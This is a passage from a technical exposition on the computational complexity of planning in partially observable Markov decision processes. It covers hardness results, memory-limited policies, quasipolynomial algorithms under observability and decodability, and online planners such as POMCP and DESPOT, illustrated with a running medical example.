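Checking a single clause also keeps the POMDP small. The hidden state only has to record which clause the environment picked, which variable comes next, whether the clause is already true and what the latest coin toss showed, rather than the values of all the variables. For a formula with 200 clauses and 60 variables, half of them set by coins, fewer than 50,000 states are enough, and each action leads from a state to at most two others. Yet there are 2³⁰ possible sequences of tosses, more than a billion, and the agent may need a different response to each. The horizon is also short, at 2k + 2 steps for k variables in the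 original construction, a figure that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected in an *Erratum*.

A PSPACE-complete problem must also be solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. An algorithm can do this here by going through the tree one path at a time. At each level of the current path, it keeps the action it is trying, a running total for that action and the best total so far. When it finishes a branch, it adds the result to the level above and erases the rest, so it can reuse the memory. For 30 steps it never stores more than 30 levels, although it may still need the time to go through 10²³ paths.

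Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem becomes NP-complete if the agent receives no observations. A policy is then a list of n actions, which is quick to check by updating the state probabilities after each action.

### Whether the policy has a short description

A difficult calculation can have a short answer. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the example of the halting problem, where no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but each answer is a single bit. Perhaps the best policy for a POMDP also always has a compact form, such as a small program that reads the history and returns an action. A designer could spend years finding that program, and the agent could then run it with little computation.

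Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even with unlimited computation beforehand, an agent probably cannot, in general, carry out an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it acts.

In the formula game, some true formulas probably have no winning policy that can be written as a small, fast program. If every true formula had one, "this formula is true" would mean "there is a small program such that, for every sequence of coin tosses, the program's responses make the formula true". That statement has one "there is" and one "for every" in place of the long alternation of the two. Questions of this simpler form make up a class called Σ₂ᴾ, so all of PSPACE would be contained in Σ₂ᴾ, which most researchers think very unlikely.

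*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the argument to nearly optimal policies, under a somewhat different assumption. Unless a hierarchy of complexity classes above PSPACE collapses, some POMDPs have no nearly optimal policy of even quasipolynomial length, which grows roughly like N^(log N) rather than like a fixed power of N.

Liberatore finds the same obstacle when the agent sees the state perfectly but the description lists variables instead of states. Ten coins, with one action for tossing each, can be described in a few lines, but tables for them would need 2¹⁰ states and 10 × 2²⁰ transition probabilities. Some problems described by variables have no optimal policy of polynomial size, even if the policy can be any logical circuit that takes in the state and outputs an action. This result again assumes that the polynomial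 hierarchy (the sequence of classes that includes NP and Σ₂ᴾ) does not collapse, which is unproven.

Another hardness result for this kind of description needs no such assumption. Lusena and colleagues prove that approximating the best policy to within a fixed amount is EXP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. However, their example relies on rewards so large that writing one out in full can take exponentially many digits.

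### Settling for nearly the best

The clause game by itself shows little about how hard it is to approximate the best policy. With 200 clauses and 30 coin tosses, a false formula might fail on only one clause and one sequence of tosses. The best expected reward would then fall short of 1 by less than five trillionths, a difference too small to matter to any doctor. Golowich and colleagues point out that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the 1987 proof therefore rules out only approximations with exponentially small error.

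Widening the gap is easy when the agent sees nothing. Lusena and colleagues chain together m² copies of the game for a formula with m clauses, and give a reward only if the agent passes every copy. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can repeat it and pass them all. Otherwise, every assignment fails at least one clause, so the agent passes a single copy with probability at most 1 − 1/m and all of them with probability at most e^(−m).

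This no longer works with coin tosses, because the agent may fail only on very rare sequences. Lusena and colleagues instead start from Adi Shamir's theorem that any PSPACE problem can be translated into a formula that the agent can make true either almost always or almost never. But a formula can be false while nearly all its clauses are true, so the POMDP has to check the whole formula rather than one random clause, and it has too few states to store all the values.

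The solution is to make the agent remember the variables' values. Once every variable has a value, the process goes through the formula and asks the agent for each variable's value again when it appears. The agent could cheat by giving whatever answer satisfies the current clause. To discourage this, the process picks one variable at random at the start, secretly stores its value, and compares it with the agent's answers. If an answer doesn't match the stored value, the agent gets no reward in any later round.

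Over many rounds, cheating adds little to what the agent can earn. Suppose there are 60 variables and 1,000 rounds, and the translation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of error. If the answer to the original problem is yes, the agent can earn at least 999. If it is no, honest play earns less than 1 on average and cheating adds at most 120 over the whole game, so the total is at most 121. An estimate within a factor of two of the true value would be enough to tell these cases apart. With more rounds, a much cruder estimate would also be enough. For any relative error below 100 per cent, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the optimal value to within that error unless P = PSPACE.

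An absolute error is meaningful only if the rewards have a fixed scale, because multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000. Golowich and colleagues state that even when the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the problem is still PSPACE-hard for a constant absolute error. They credit several papers from the 1990s and one by Lusena and colleagues. Some restricted models are exceptions. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko found in 1996 that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal if each observation is compatible with only a few states.

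### No limit on the horizon

If the process can run forever, the question can become undecidable, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. They started from a machine that reads a string of letters and moves between its states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string leads it to accept with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that acts without useful observations faces the same problem, because its actions correspond to the letters and its plan to the string.

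The result covers discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. It holds even though discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. If γ = 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds at most 0.00027. A planner can therefore approximate the optimal value to any desired accuracy by solving a long enough finite problem.

Approximation cannot always determine whether the optimal value reaches an exact threshold. A good enough approximation is sufficient when the value is clearly above or below the threshold, but when the two are equal, the approximations get closer without ever deciding the question. For discounted problems, undecidability is therefore less of a practical obstacle than PSPACE-hardness, which already affects short horizons and rough estimates. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic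 planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad class of problems in which an agent with only probabilistic information about the state acts for an unlimited time. Without discounting, the distant future can matter as much as the present, so cutting the problem off after 100 steps no longer guarantees a good approximation.

### Which restrictions help

Bovy and colleagues mainly study agents that must do well in the worst of several environments, but they also fill many gaps in the results for a single environment. The table lists the finite-horizon results they prove or collect.

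| Type of problem | What the agent observes | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | the state, every time | in P |
| Blind | nothing | NP-complete |
| Intermittently observable | the state with a fixed probability, otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| Semi-observable | the state with a probability that depends on the state, otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| Deterministic POMDP | a fixed signal for each state, with no randomness after the start | NP-complete |
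| Revealing POMDP | the state with some positive probability, otherwise possibly another signal | PSPACE-hard |
| General POMDP | any signal | PSPACE-complete |

The problems in NP are those in which the best policy has a short description. Suppose the doctor's laboratory sometimes identifies the infection exactly and otherwise sends back a blank form. She learns nothing between two identifications, so her belief depends only on what the last one showed, when it came and what she has done since. If her policy is deterministic, her actions since then are determined by the last identification, its date and today's date. Her policy therefore fits in a table with at most one entry for each combination of those three.

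Deterministic problems are also simpler because each starting state leads to exactly one history under a fixed policy. The number of histories that can occur under that policy is therefore at most the number of states, and the policy needs entries only for those histories.

More surprisingly, the problem stays PSPACE-hard in the revealing case. Bovy and colleagues show this by taking a POMDP built from a quantified formula and changing it so that the agent sees the true state half the time. All rewards in their construction are zero or negative, and the formula is true only if the agent can achieve an expected reward of exactly zero. The agent must therefore avoid every possible loss, including losses in the rare runs in which it never sees the true state and so faces the original problem.

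Over 30 steps, such a run has a probability of about one in a billion. The proof shows that finding the exact optimum is hard, but an agent that ignored those runs would lose very little. When every observation is informative enough, Golowich and colleagues get much better results by seeking only a nearly optimal policy.

More information can even make planning harder. Pla and colleagues study agents that see the current state and get an exact forecast. With one-step look-ahead, the agent knows before choosing which state each action would lead to, and with two-step look-ahead, it knows the outcome of every sequence of two actions. Their example is traffic apps, which use reports from drivers further ahead to predict conditions along different routes.

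Without a forecast, these problems are solvable in polynomial time for discounted or long-run average rewards. Pla and colleagues show that this remains true for one-step look-ahead and give a linear program that finds the best policy. With look-ahead of two or more steps, the problem is NP-hard.

The policy must also respond to the forecast. With 20 states and 5 actions, a one-step forecast can take 20⁵ = 3.2 million forms. A two-step forecast covers 5 first outcomes and 25 second ones, so it can take up to 20³⁰ forms, about 10³⁹. The number of forms cannot fully explain the difficulty, because it also grows exponentially with the number of actions in the one-step case, and the linear program still solves that case efficiently. An agent can always ignore the forecast and solve the ordinary problem, but it then loses any benefit from the forecast.

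### Hard cases and typical ones

All these hardness results are about the worst case. No fast algorithm succeeds on every POMDP, unless complexity classes that look different turn out to be the same. The results don't show how many POMDPs are difficult, or whether a difficult one will ever come up in a hospital or in robotics. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many problems, though nobody can guarantee this in advance for all of them.

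The examples in the proofs are also rather unusual. In the formula game, the agent most needs to know the hidden clause, but it gets no information about it until the game is over. Golowich and colleagues make a similar criticism of the simpler 1987 reduction for NP-hardness, in which the agent observes nothing. Real sensors usually give noisy information rather than none. The original tiger problem has a tree with 10²³ paths for 30 steps, but it is easy to solve exactly because it has only two hidden states and few reachable beliefs.

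We can't assume that practical problems are generally easy. Golowich and colleagues describe the results of practical heuristics as promising but limited, since even the better ones may find a policy that is only locally optimal. A good result on one problem also may not carry over to the next, because the proofs rule out a general guarantee. Lusena and colleagues suggest that testing an approximate planner on examples may be the most suitable way to judge it for anyone who wants an answer in reasonable time.

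## Remembering less: short histories and small controllers

The doctor's table for a 30-day course has about 1.07 billion entries, one for every sequence of test results. If she bases her decisions on only part of the history, the table is smaller and there are fewer policies to search. But the best of these may be worse than the best policy overall.

### Policies that use less of the history

A memoryless policy depends only on the latest observation. The doctor's version has three entries, for a positive test, a negative test and the first morning, when there is no test yet. That makes 2³ = 8 policies, whether the course lasts two days or 30.

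A time-dependent memoryless policy also uses the date. It has one entry for the first morning and two for each later morning, or 2n − 1 in total. With the original drug, which keeps its strength, the best policy overall is of this kind, so the doctor can ignore earlier tests without doing any worse.

A finite-state controller replaces the history with a fixed number of memory states, or nodes. At each step, the agent takes the action listed at its current node, then moves to the node listed there for the observation it receives. The controller below starts at A and treats the patient every morning from the second positive test onwards.

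| Node | Action | Next node after a positive test | Next node after a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | B | A |
| B | wait | C | B |
| C | treat | C | C |

If the tests come back −, +, −, −, +, the doctor moves to nodes A, B, B, B and C, and begins treatment on the sixth morning. Node B still records the first positive test, even if it was three weeks ago. A policy based on only the last few tests would have lost it by then. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) points out that controllers can remember events from arbitrarily far back, but only a limited number of them.

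With m nodes and a fixed starting node, there are (|A| · m^|O|)^m ways to fill in a controller, because each node needs one action, plus a next node for each observation. The table compares the classes for the doctor.

| What the doctor uses | Entries for 30 days | Policies for 5 days | Policies for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest test | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Latest test and date | 59 | 512 | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |
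| Last two tests and date | 115 | 32,768 | 4.2 × 10³⁴ |
| Controller with three nodes | 9 | 5,832 | 5,832 |
| Controller with four nodes | 12 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Full history | 1.07 billion | 2.1 billion | a number with 323 million digits |

Small controllers are also quick to evaluate. The current node and the hidden state together determine the chances of everything that follows, so the value of being at node m in state s with t steps left is

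V_t(m, s) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · P(o | s′, a) · V_{t−1}(m′, s′),

where a is the action at m, m′ is the node that o leads to, and the sum runs over next states and observations. If the infection is either bacterial or viral, a three-node controller has six combinations of node and state. A 30-day course then takes 180 values, instead of a sum over a billion histories.

### Searching for the best small policy

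Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, as Michael Littman proved in 1994, and Meuleau and colleagues extended this result to controllers of any fixed size. They treat the controller and the environment as one larger process, in which the agent sees the controller's current node but not the environment's hidden state. Choosing a controller is then the same as choosing a memoryless policy for the larger process. Finding the best controller of a fixed size is easier than the general problem, which is PSPACE-hard.

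Backward induction fails here because the entries depend on each other. Suppose that after a positive test, a second dose of the drug brings a negative test with probability only 0.1. On the second morning, after a positive test, the doctor should treat if she waited the day before (a 0.7 chance of a negative test against 0.2) and wait if she treated (0.2 against 0.1). If she remembers her actions, she has a separate entry for each case. If she uses only the latest test and the date, both cases share one entry, and the right choice for it depends on the entry for the first morning, which backward induction has not reached yet.

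A memoryless agent that doesn't know the date may also need to choose at random. In Kaelbling's (1996) example of an agent looking for a printer, every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average, because the agent repeats the same action whenever its surroundings look the same and can go round in circles forever. If the agent knows the date, it uses each entry in its policy at most once per run, so it can make its random draws in advance. A deterministic policy is then enough, as it is with full memory.

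When the date is not available, finding the best randomised policy is a difficult optimisation problem with many local optima. In *Open Problem*, Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) asked for a method that solves it exactly or approximately under mild conditions.

Meuleau and colleagues use branch-and-bound for deterministic controllers. The algorithm builds a controller one choice at a time, starting with the actions and then adding the links between nodes. For each partial controller, it calculates an upper bound on the reward by assuming that the agent can see the hidden state when it makes the remaining choices. If this bound is below the value of a complete controller already found, the algorithm drops the partial one, because no completion of it can be best. It also skips controllers that differ only in how their nodes are numbered, which removes up to 23 of every 24 candidates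 when there are four nodes.

Branch-and-bound always finds the best controller of the chosen size, but in the worst case it has to examine nearly every one. It did much better on a set of mazes in which the agent senses only its orientation and the walls around it, and sometimes slips. These mazes require a controller with four nodes, and with nine observations and four actions there are 4⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, such controllers. On 1999 computers, the search found the best one for a maze with almost 1,000 states in under six hours. The search time grew almost in proportion to the number of states.

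The other method they tested, gradient ascent, works with randomised controllers. Each node has a probability for every action and every link, and the expected reward changes smoothly with these probabilities. The algorithm calculates which small adjustment raises the reward fastest, makes it, and repeats. It stops at a local optimum, where no small adjustment helps, even if a very different controller would do better.

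Branch-and-bound was clearly faster on a simple delivery task. An agent moves along a row of locations and earns a reward each time it returns to the unloading end after visiting the loading end. The locations in between all look the same, and the agent cannot sense whether it has a load. A controller with two nodes solves the problem, one for the way out and one for the way back. A deterministic agent without memory always moves in the same direction between the ends, so it never completes a round trip. Gradient ascent became numerically unstable as the row got longer.

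A search may also benefit from more memory than the final policy needs. *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 2013) tested local search and two related methods on ten POMDPs, running each method 100 times per problem. In the policies searched, the latest observation and the current memory state determine the action and the next memory state. With spare memory states, the methods were more likely to find a policy of optimal value, perhaps because more of the candidates then have that value. The extra states also slowed each search.

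### What the missing memory costs

There is no limit to how much an agent can lose by forgetting. Suppose the laboratory identifies a patient's infection as bacterial or viral on the first day, with equal probability, and the doctor chooses a drug on the last. The right drug has utility x and the wrong one −x, and the tests in between give no information about the type of infection. If the doctor remembers the first result, she gets x, but if she knows only the latest result and the date, she has to guess, and her expected utility is 0. Forgetting therefore loses her x, which can be arbitrarily large. The standard example is a maze in Littman's 1994 paper, where the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the full history.

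Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, examined whether such examples are typical. They looked for the best time-dependent memoryless policy over 20 steps for each of 28 problems from a public library, most with fewer than 20 hidden states.

They wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each policy entry is 0 or 1, and the remaining unknowns are the probabilities of the states, observations and actions at each step. Within an hour, the solver found a memoryless policy and proved it the best for 24 of the 28 problems, and it came within 1 per cent of the optimum on the other four.

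Computing the best policy that uses the full history was too hard, so Cohen and Parmentier compared the results with an upper bound. They got it by letting the policy entries take values between 0 and 1. By itself, this change gives the reward of an agent that can see the hidden state. Additional constraints lower the bound, but never below what the best policy with full memory can achieve. They then calculated

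gap = (upper bound − value of the memoryless policy) / upper bound.

Cohen and Parmentier report a gap of at most 20 per cent for 60 per cent of the problems, though in their individual results 20 of the 28 problems, or 71 per cent, are within that limit. The true loss on these 20 problems may be smaller than the gap, since the upper bound can exceed what any policy achieves.

On the tiger problem, however, the gap was 122 per cent, which means the best memoryless policy has a negative expected reward while the upper bound is positive. Opening a door after a single sound has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and an agent without memory cannot combine two sounds.

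So memory seems to matter much less in many standard test problems than the worst case suggests. These problems are small, though, and nobody chose them to represent hospitals or robots in general. The method is probably more useful than the average result, because a designer can compute the gap for a particular problem. A memoryless policy is good enough if the gap is small, but a large gap means that either the policy is poor or the upper bound is too high.

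### When recent history is enough

Guarantees for a whole class of problems need some assumption about the observations. Golowich and colleagues use one called observability, which Even-Dar and others introduced in 2007. Under a belief b, the next observation is o with probability (Ob)(o) = Σ b(s) P(o | s), with s running over all states. Let ‖b − b′‖ be the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The observations are γ-observable, for some γ above 0, if every pair of beliefs b and b′ satisfies

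‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖.

Beliefs that are far apart must therefore predict clearly different observations. If a sensor shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, the predicted observations differ half as much as the beliefs do, so γ = 0.5. For the sounds in the tiger problem, γ = 0.7, because when the probability that the tiger is on the left rises by d, the probability of a sound from the left rises by 0.85d − 0.15d = 0.7d.

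The condition has to hold for beliefs, not just for individual states. Suppose an infection is either bacterial or viral, the patient either is or isn't allergic to the drug, and each laboratory report reveals one of these two facts, picked at random. Any two of the four states produce different reports on average. But a belief split equally between "bacterial and allergic" and "viral and not allergic" predicts exactly the same reports as one split equally between "bacterial and not allergic" and "viral and allergic", so γ = 0. Golowich and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about satisfiability, planning can still take exponential time when the condition is only required for pairs of states.

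Observability makes an agent's belief depend less on its starting point as observations accumulate. Suppose two agents hear the same sounds from the tiger, which stays where it is. One starts with a 50 per cent probability that the tiger is on the left, and the other with 90 per cent. Once they have heard four more sounds from the right than from the left, these probabilities have fallen to 0.1 and 0.9 per cent, so the agents almost agree.

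The general proof measures the distance between the true belief and a wrong one by relative entropy. A change of state cannot increase this distance, because the same transition probabilities apply to both beliefs. An observation reduces it on average, and the reduction is larger when the two beliefs predict more different observations. Under observability, beliefs that are far apart always predict different observations, so the error keeps shrinking. If the wrong belief starts out uniform, the expected distance after t steps is at most

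(1 − γ⁴)^t · |S|.

The planner can therefore keep only the last L actions and observations, assume a uniform belief before them, and update it with Bayes' rule. It then runs backward induction over the possible recent histories, of which there are about (|A||O|)^L. The error shrinks exponentially with L, so L has to grow only logarithmically with the problem's size. Even-Dar and others had shown only a polynomial decrease, which would require L to be polynomial in the horizon and make the number of recent histories exponential.

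For an expected utility within ε of the best, the running time is

n · (|O||A|)^(C · log(|S|n/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. For fixed γ and ε, this is quasipolynomial. To see where such a function lies, take N = 1,000. Then N³ is 10⁹, N^(log₂ N) is about 10³⁰ and 2^N is about 10³⁰¹.

The result holds however the hidden state changes. Earlier proofs that short memory is enough assumed that every action mixes the states thoroughly, which is unrealistic for most systems. A hospital, for example, can buy a better test but has little control over how an infection develops.

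The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. With ten states and γ = 0.5, the bound guarantees an expected distance below 0.01 only after 108 steps. With two actions and ten observations, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ recent histories of that length. The influence of older events on beliefs can fade much faster than the bound guarantees, as in the tiger example, but the guarantee does not cover using a shorter history.

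### Guessing the state

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a condition that is easier to check. A decoder is a rule, possibly a random one, that guesses the hidden state from a single observation. The observations are ρ-decodable if some decoder guesses correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. In symbols, every state s must satisfy

Σ P(o | s) · D(s | o) ≥ ρ, with o running over all observations,

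where D(s | o) is the probability that the decoder guesses s after seeing o.

With the sensor that shows the true state half the time, treating the displayed state as the true one gives ρ of at least 0.5. The laboratory that reports one of two facts also allows ρ = 0.5, because the decoder can keep the reported fact and toss a coin for the other. In that example γ was 0, so decodability covers some problems that observability excludes. Conversely, Dobson and colleagues prove that γ-observable observations are at least (γ²/9)-decodable. A linear program finds the best decoder in polynomial time, while finding the largest γ is NP-hard.

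Even an observation that carries no information is decodable to some extent, since a random guess of the state is right with probability 1/|S|. The condition therefore helps only if ρ stays well above zero as the number of states grows.

If the agent knew that a guess was correct, it could forget everything that came before, as in a fully observed problem. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that seven guesses in a row are all wrong is at most 0.5⁷ = 1/128. The probability that at least one of them is correct is therefore over 99 per cent. But the agent doesn't know which guess to trust, so the algorithm keeps track of all the possibilities:

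1. It finds the best decoder in advance, then applies it to every observation and records the guess.
2. It keeps the last L actions, observations and guesses.
3. For each q from 0 to L − 1, it supposes that the most recent reliable guess came q steps ago. It starts from the guessed state and applies Bayes' rule to everything that has happened since, which gives a belief φ_q.
4. It also keeps a weight w_q, the probability that the most recent reliable guess came q steps ago. The agent's overall belief is then Σ w_q φ_q.
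5. After each step, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and rounds them to a fine grid.
6. To choose the actions, it runs backward induction in advance over all combinations of date, recent record and rounded weights.

(Near the start of a run, there may not have been a reliable guess yet. The algorithm includes this possibility with its own weight and starts that calculation from b₀.)

For example, suppose a robot's sensor showed room 2, the robot moved one room to the right, and the sensor now shows room 7. If the latest reading is reliable, the robot is in room 7. If the previous reading was the last reliable one, it is in room 3. If these two cases have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the robot's belief is 20 per cent room 7 and 80 per cent room 3.

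The actual proof needs more than seven steps. A decoder may guess some states correctly more often than others, so a correct guess could itself give information about the state. The proof therefore counts only some correct guesses as reliable, so that the chance of a reliable guess is exactly ρ/2 for every state. With ρ = 0.5, it then takes 17 steps to be 99 per cent sure of a reliable guess. A long run also contains many stretches of L steps, and each one needs a reliable guess, so L has to grow with the logarithm of the horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a permitted total error of 1, the formula gives L = 61 for 1,000 steps. For a 30-step course it gives L = 33, which is longer than the whole history, so limiting memory to L steps saves nothing.

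Golowich and colleagues discard older observations, so they need the effect of those observations on the belief to fade. Dobson and colleagues do not need this, because their weights retain the older history's information about which recent guesses to trust. The belief can depend on the whole history, as long as a short record and L weights are enough to approximately reconstruct that belief. They describe a sensor for which the time to forget grows in proportion to the number of states. With this sensor, a planner that relied on forgetting would need exponentially many recent histories, while their algorithm still runs in quasipolynomial time.

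Its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the input multiplied by

(C₁|A||O||S|n/ε)^(C₂ · log(C₃n/ε)/ρ),

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. For observable problems with a long horizon, the older algorithm has the better bound. Both algorithms produce a finite-state controller with a very large number of nodes. To remember its current node, the agent needs only on the order of (log K)² bits if the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations are all at most K. Dobson and colleagues leave open whether fewer bits would be enough.

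### Why the logarithm stays in the exponent

These problems probably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The evidence comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the unproven assumption that every algorithm for satisfiability with three variables per clause needs time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which could hold even if an algorithm took only 2^√k steps for k variables.

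Under this hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find an ε-optimal policy for every γ-observable problem in time

M^(o(log(M/ε)/γ)), with M = |S||A||O|n,

where o(·) stands for anything that grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. The logarithm in the exponent is therefore unavoidable, even for a constant γ and a constant error such as 0.1.

Lower bounds of this form usually come from translating a formula with k variables into a planning problem of size about N = 2^√k. Then N^(log₂ N) is 2^k, so a planner much faster than that would solve satisfiability faster than the hypothesis allows.

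The same lower bound applies to decodable problems, because problems with a constant γ also have a constant ρ. For observable problems, the upper and lower bounds differ because the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows like 1/γ⁴, while the lower bound requires only 1/γ. For γ = 0.1, these factors are 10,000 and 10.

### Deciding which observations to drop

Another way to shorten the history is to leave out one kind of observation, such as one of two daily tests. Even checking whether this is safe can be hard. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies when a system can drop an input without changing its best actions, including ties.

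In one of his examples, a vehicle has two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the utility of each action.

| Sensor readings | Brake | Steer | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Without the second sensor, the vehicle cannot tell 00 from 01. Braking is better on average when the first reading is 0, but it is the wrong action at 01, so expected utility falls from 3.5 to 3. By the standard Simas uses, the second sensor is necessary, though a designer who can accept a loss of 0.5 might still remove it.

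With a full table, the check is easy because an algorithm can look for two rows that agree on all the remaining inputs but have different best actions. If a compact circuit calculates the utilities instead, the number of rows can be exponential in the size of the circuit. Simas shows that checking a single input is then coNP-complete, even with only two actions. A problem is in coNP when its "no" answers have short proofs, and here a pair of conflicting rows is such a proof. Sequential planning has the same difficulty because it includes one-step decisions as a special case.

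Choosing which inputs to keep within a fixed budget can be harder still. If every combination of readings is possible, there is exactly one smallest safe set, made up of the inputs that are individually necessary. If some combinations never occur, there may be several. For example, when two sensors always agree, the designer can drop either one but not both. The designer then has to search for a good set as well as check it, and the problem becomes complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of questions with one "there is" followed by one "for every".

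Testing on examples can underestimate how much of the input is needed to reproduce a program's answers. Simas examined a fixed program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's answers. Reproducing its answers on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, requires 15 blocks.

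## Planning only from where the agent stands

Short histories and small controllers simplify the policy, but the planner must still work it all out before the first day. Over a 30-day course, the doctor uses only 30 of the 1.07 billion entries in her full table, one each morning. She could work out each entry on the morning she needs it and leave the others blank.

This is online planning. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, describe it as a loop:

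1. The agent searches a tree of actions and observations that starts from its current belief.
2. It takes the best first action it has found.
3. It updates its belief with the observation that follows, then searches again from there.

If the doctor looks five days ahead each morning, she searches 4⁵ = 1,024 paths a day, or at most 30,720 over the 30-day course. The full tree has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ paths.

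In the worst case, choosing only the next action is still hard. An agent that could always do it quickly would be carrying out an optimal policy in polynomial time, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed is probably impossible in general. Online planners therefore approximate. They look only D steps ahead, consider only some of the observations, and spend little time on actions that look poor. (They also drop any commitment that a fresh search would reject, such as paying after tails in counterfactual mugging.)

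### Looking only D steps ahead

Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and R, with the same discounting by γᵗ as before. Everything beyond depth D is then worth at most

γ^D · R / (1 − γ).

Ye and colleagues use γ = 0.95 and D = 90. Since 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.01, ignoring everything after step 90 loses at most 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward, 20R.

This loss doesn't build up as the agent replans. Each time, the agent can keep the rest of its previous plan and add one more step to the end. Because no reward is negative, the extra step cannot make the plan worse.

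At a depth of 10, the same formula allows a loss of 60 per cent, so a shallow search needs some estimate of what comes later. Ye and colleagues estimate this by simulating a default policy, such as random moves or a rule of thumb, from the end of each path. Without such an estimate, a doctor who looked only one day ahead would use up the weakening drug's best dose too early.

Cutting the depth is rarely enough. With three actions and two sounds, the tiger problem has 6⁹⁰ paths at depth 90, or about 10⁷⁰.

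### Sampling the observations

The sparse sampling algorithm, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 2002, draws only C observations from a simulator for each action at each node. It runs backward induction on this smaller tree, using the average over the C branches in place of the true expectation. The tree has about (|A|C)^D nodes.

Suppose a robot has two actions and a camera that can return a million different images. A full tree of depth 5 has (2 × 10⁶)⁵ = 3.2 × 10³¹ paths. If the planner samples only C = 10 images per action, the tree has 20⁵ = 3.2 million paths.

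Sampling works because the accuracy of an average depends on how many samples the planner draws, not on how many outcomes are possible. If values lie between 0 and 1, the average of 185 samples has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within 0.1 of the true value, whether there are ten possible images or a million. With enough samples at every node, the chosen action is nearly optimal, and the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states or observations.

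The size of the sampled tree still grows exponentially with depth. With 185 samples per action, the robot's tree has 370⁵ paths, almost seven trillion. Even 185 samples are too few for a firm guarantee, because errors at one level carry over to the level above. Sparse sampling also samples bad actions as often as good ones.

### Spending time on promising actions

POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, searches unevenly. It stores the belief as a collection of sampled states and runs many simulations from them. In each one, it

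1. picks a state from the collection;
2. moves down the tree, choosing an action at each node while the simulator supplies the next state and observation;
3. adds a new node when it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, and plays on from there with a default policy;
4. adds the total reward to the running averages of the actions it took along the way.

At history h, the algorithm chooses the action a with the highest value of

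Q(h, a) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(h, a)),

where Q(h, a) is the average reward after a so far, N(h) is the number of visits to h, N(h, a) is the number of times it has tried a there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions it has rarely tried. For example, suppose one action has an average of 5 after 90 trials, another has an average of 4 after 10 trials, and c = 3. The scores are about 5.7 and 6.0, so the next simulation tries the second action again.

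When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. After the real observation arrives, it keeps the simulated states that produced the same observation, and these form the new belief. The method in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* therefore needs only a simulator, with no table of probabilities. This matters in large problems because a single exact belief update can take time proportional to the square of the number of states. Silver and Veness report good play in a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶.

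POMCP finds the best action if it runs long enough, but this can take an extremely long time. Ye and colleagues cite a proof by Coquelin and Munos that the worst-case running time of POMCP's search rule is a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(…exp(1)…)).

They designed a tiny problem to show how this can happen. A man stands at one end of a dark bridge with ten positions. Each step costs 1, except that the last step off the far end is free. He can also call for rescue, which costs 20 plus his distance from the start. With γ = 0.95, walking all the way across costs 7.40 and calling at once costs 20. The default policy is to call for rescue. A simulation that takes one step forward and then calls costs 1 + 0.95 × 21 = 20.95, which is worse than calling at once. Two steps and a call cost 21.8. Walking forward looks worse and worse until a simulation goes all the way across, so POMCP tries forward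 steps less and less often. It scored −20, the same as calling at once, although there are fewer than 90,000 action sequences of up to ten steps and a simple program could check them all.

### Fixing the chance events in advance

DESPOT, the algorithm Ye and colleagues propose, draws K scenarios before the search begins. Each scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers, one for each step, that determine the outcome of every chance event. In the tiger problem, a scenario might put the tiger on the left and have 0.31 as its first number. If the agent listens first, it hears the tiger on the correct side because 0.31 is below 0.85.

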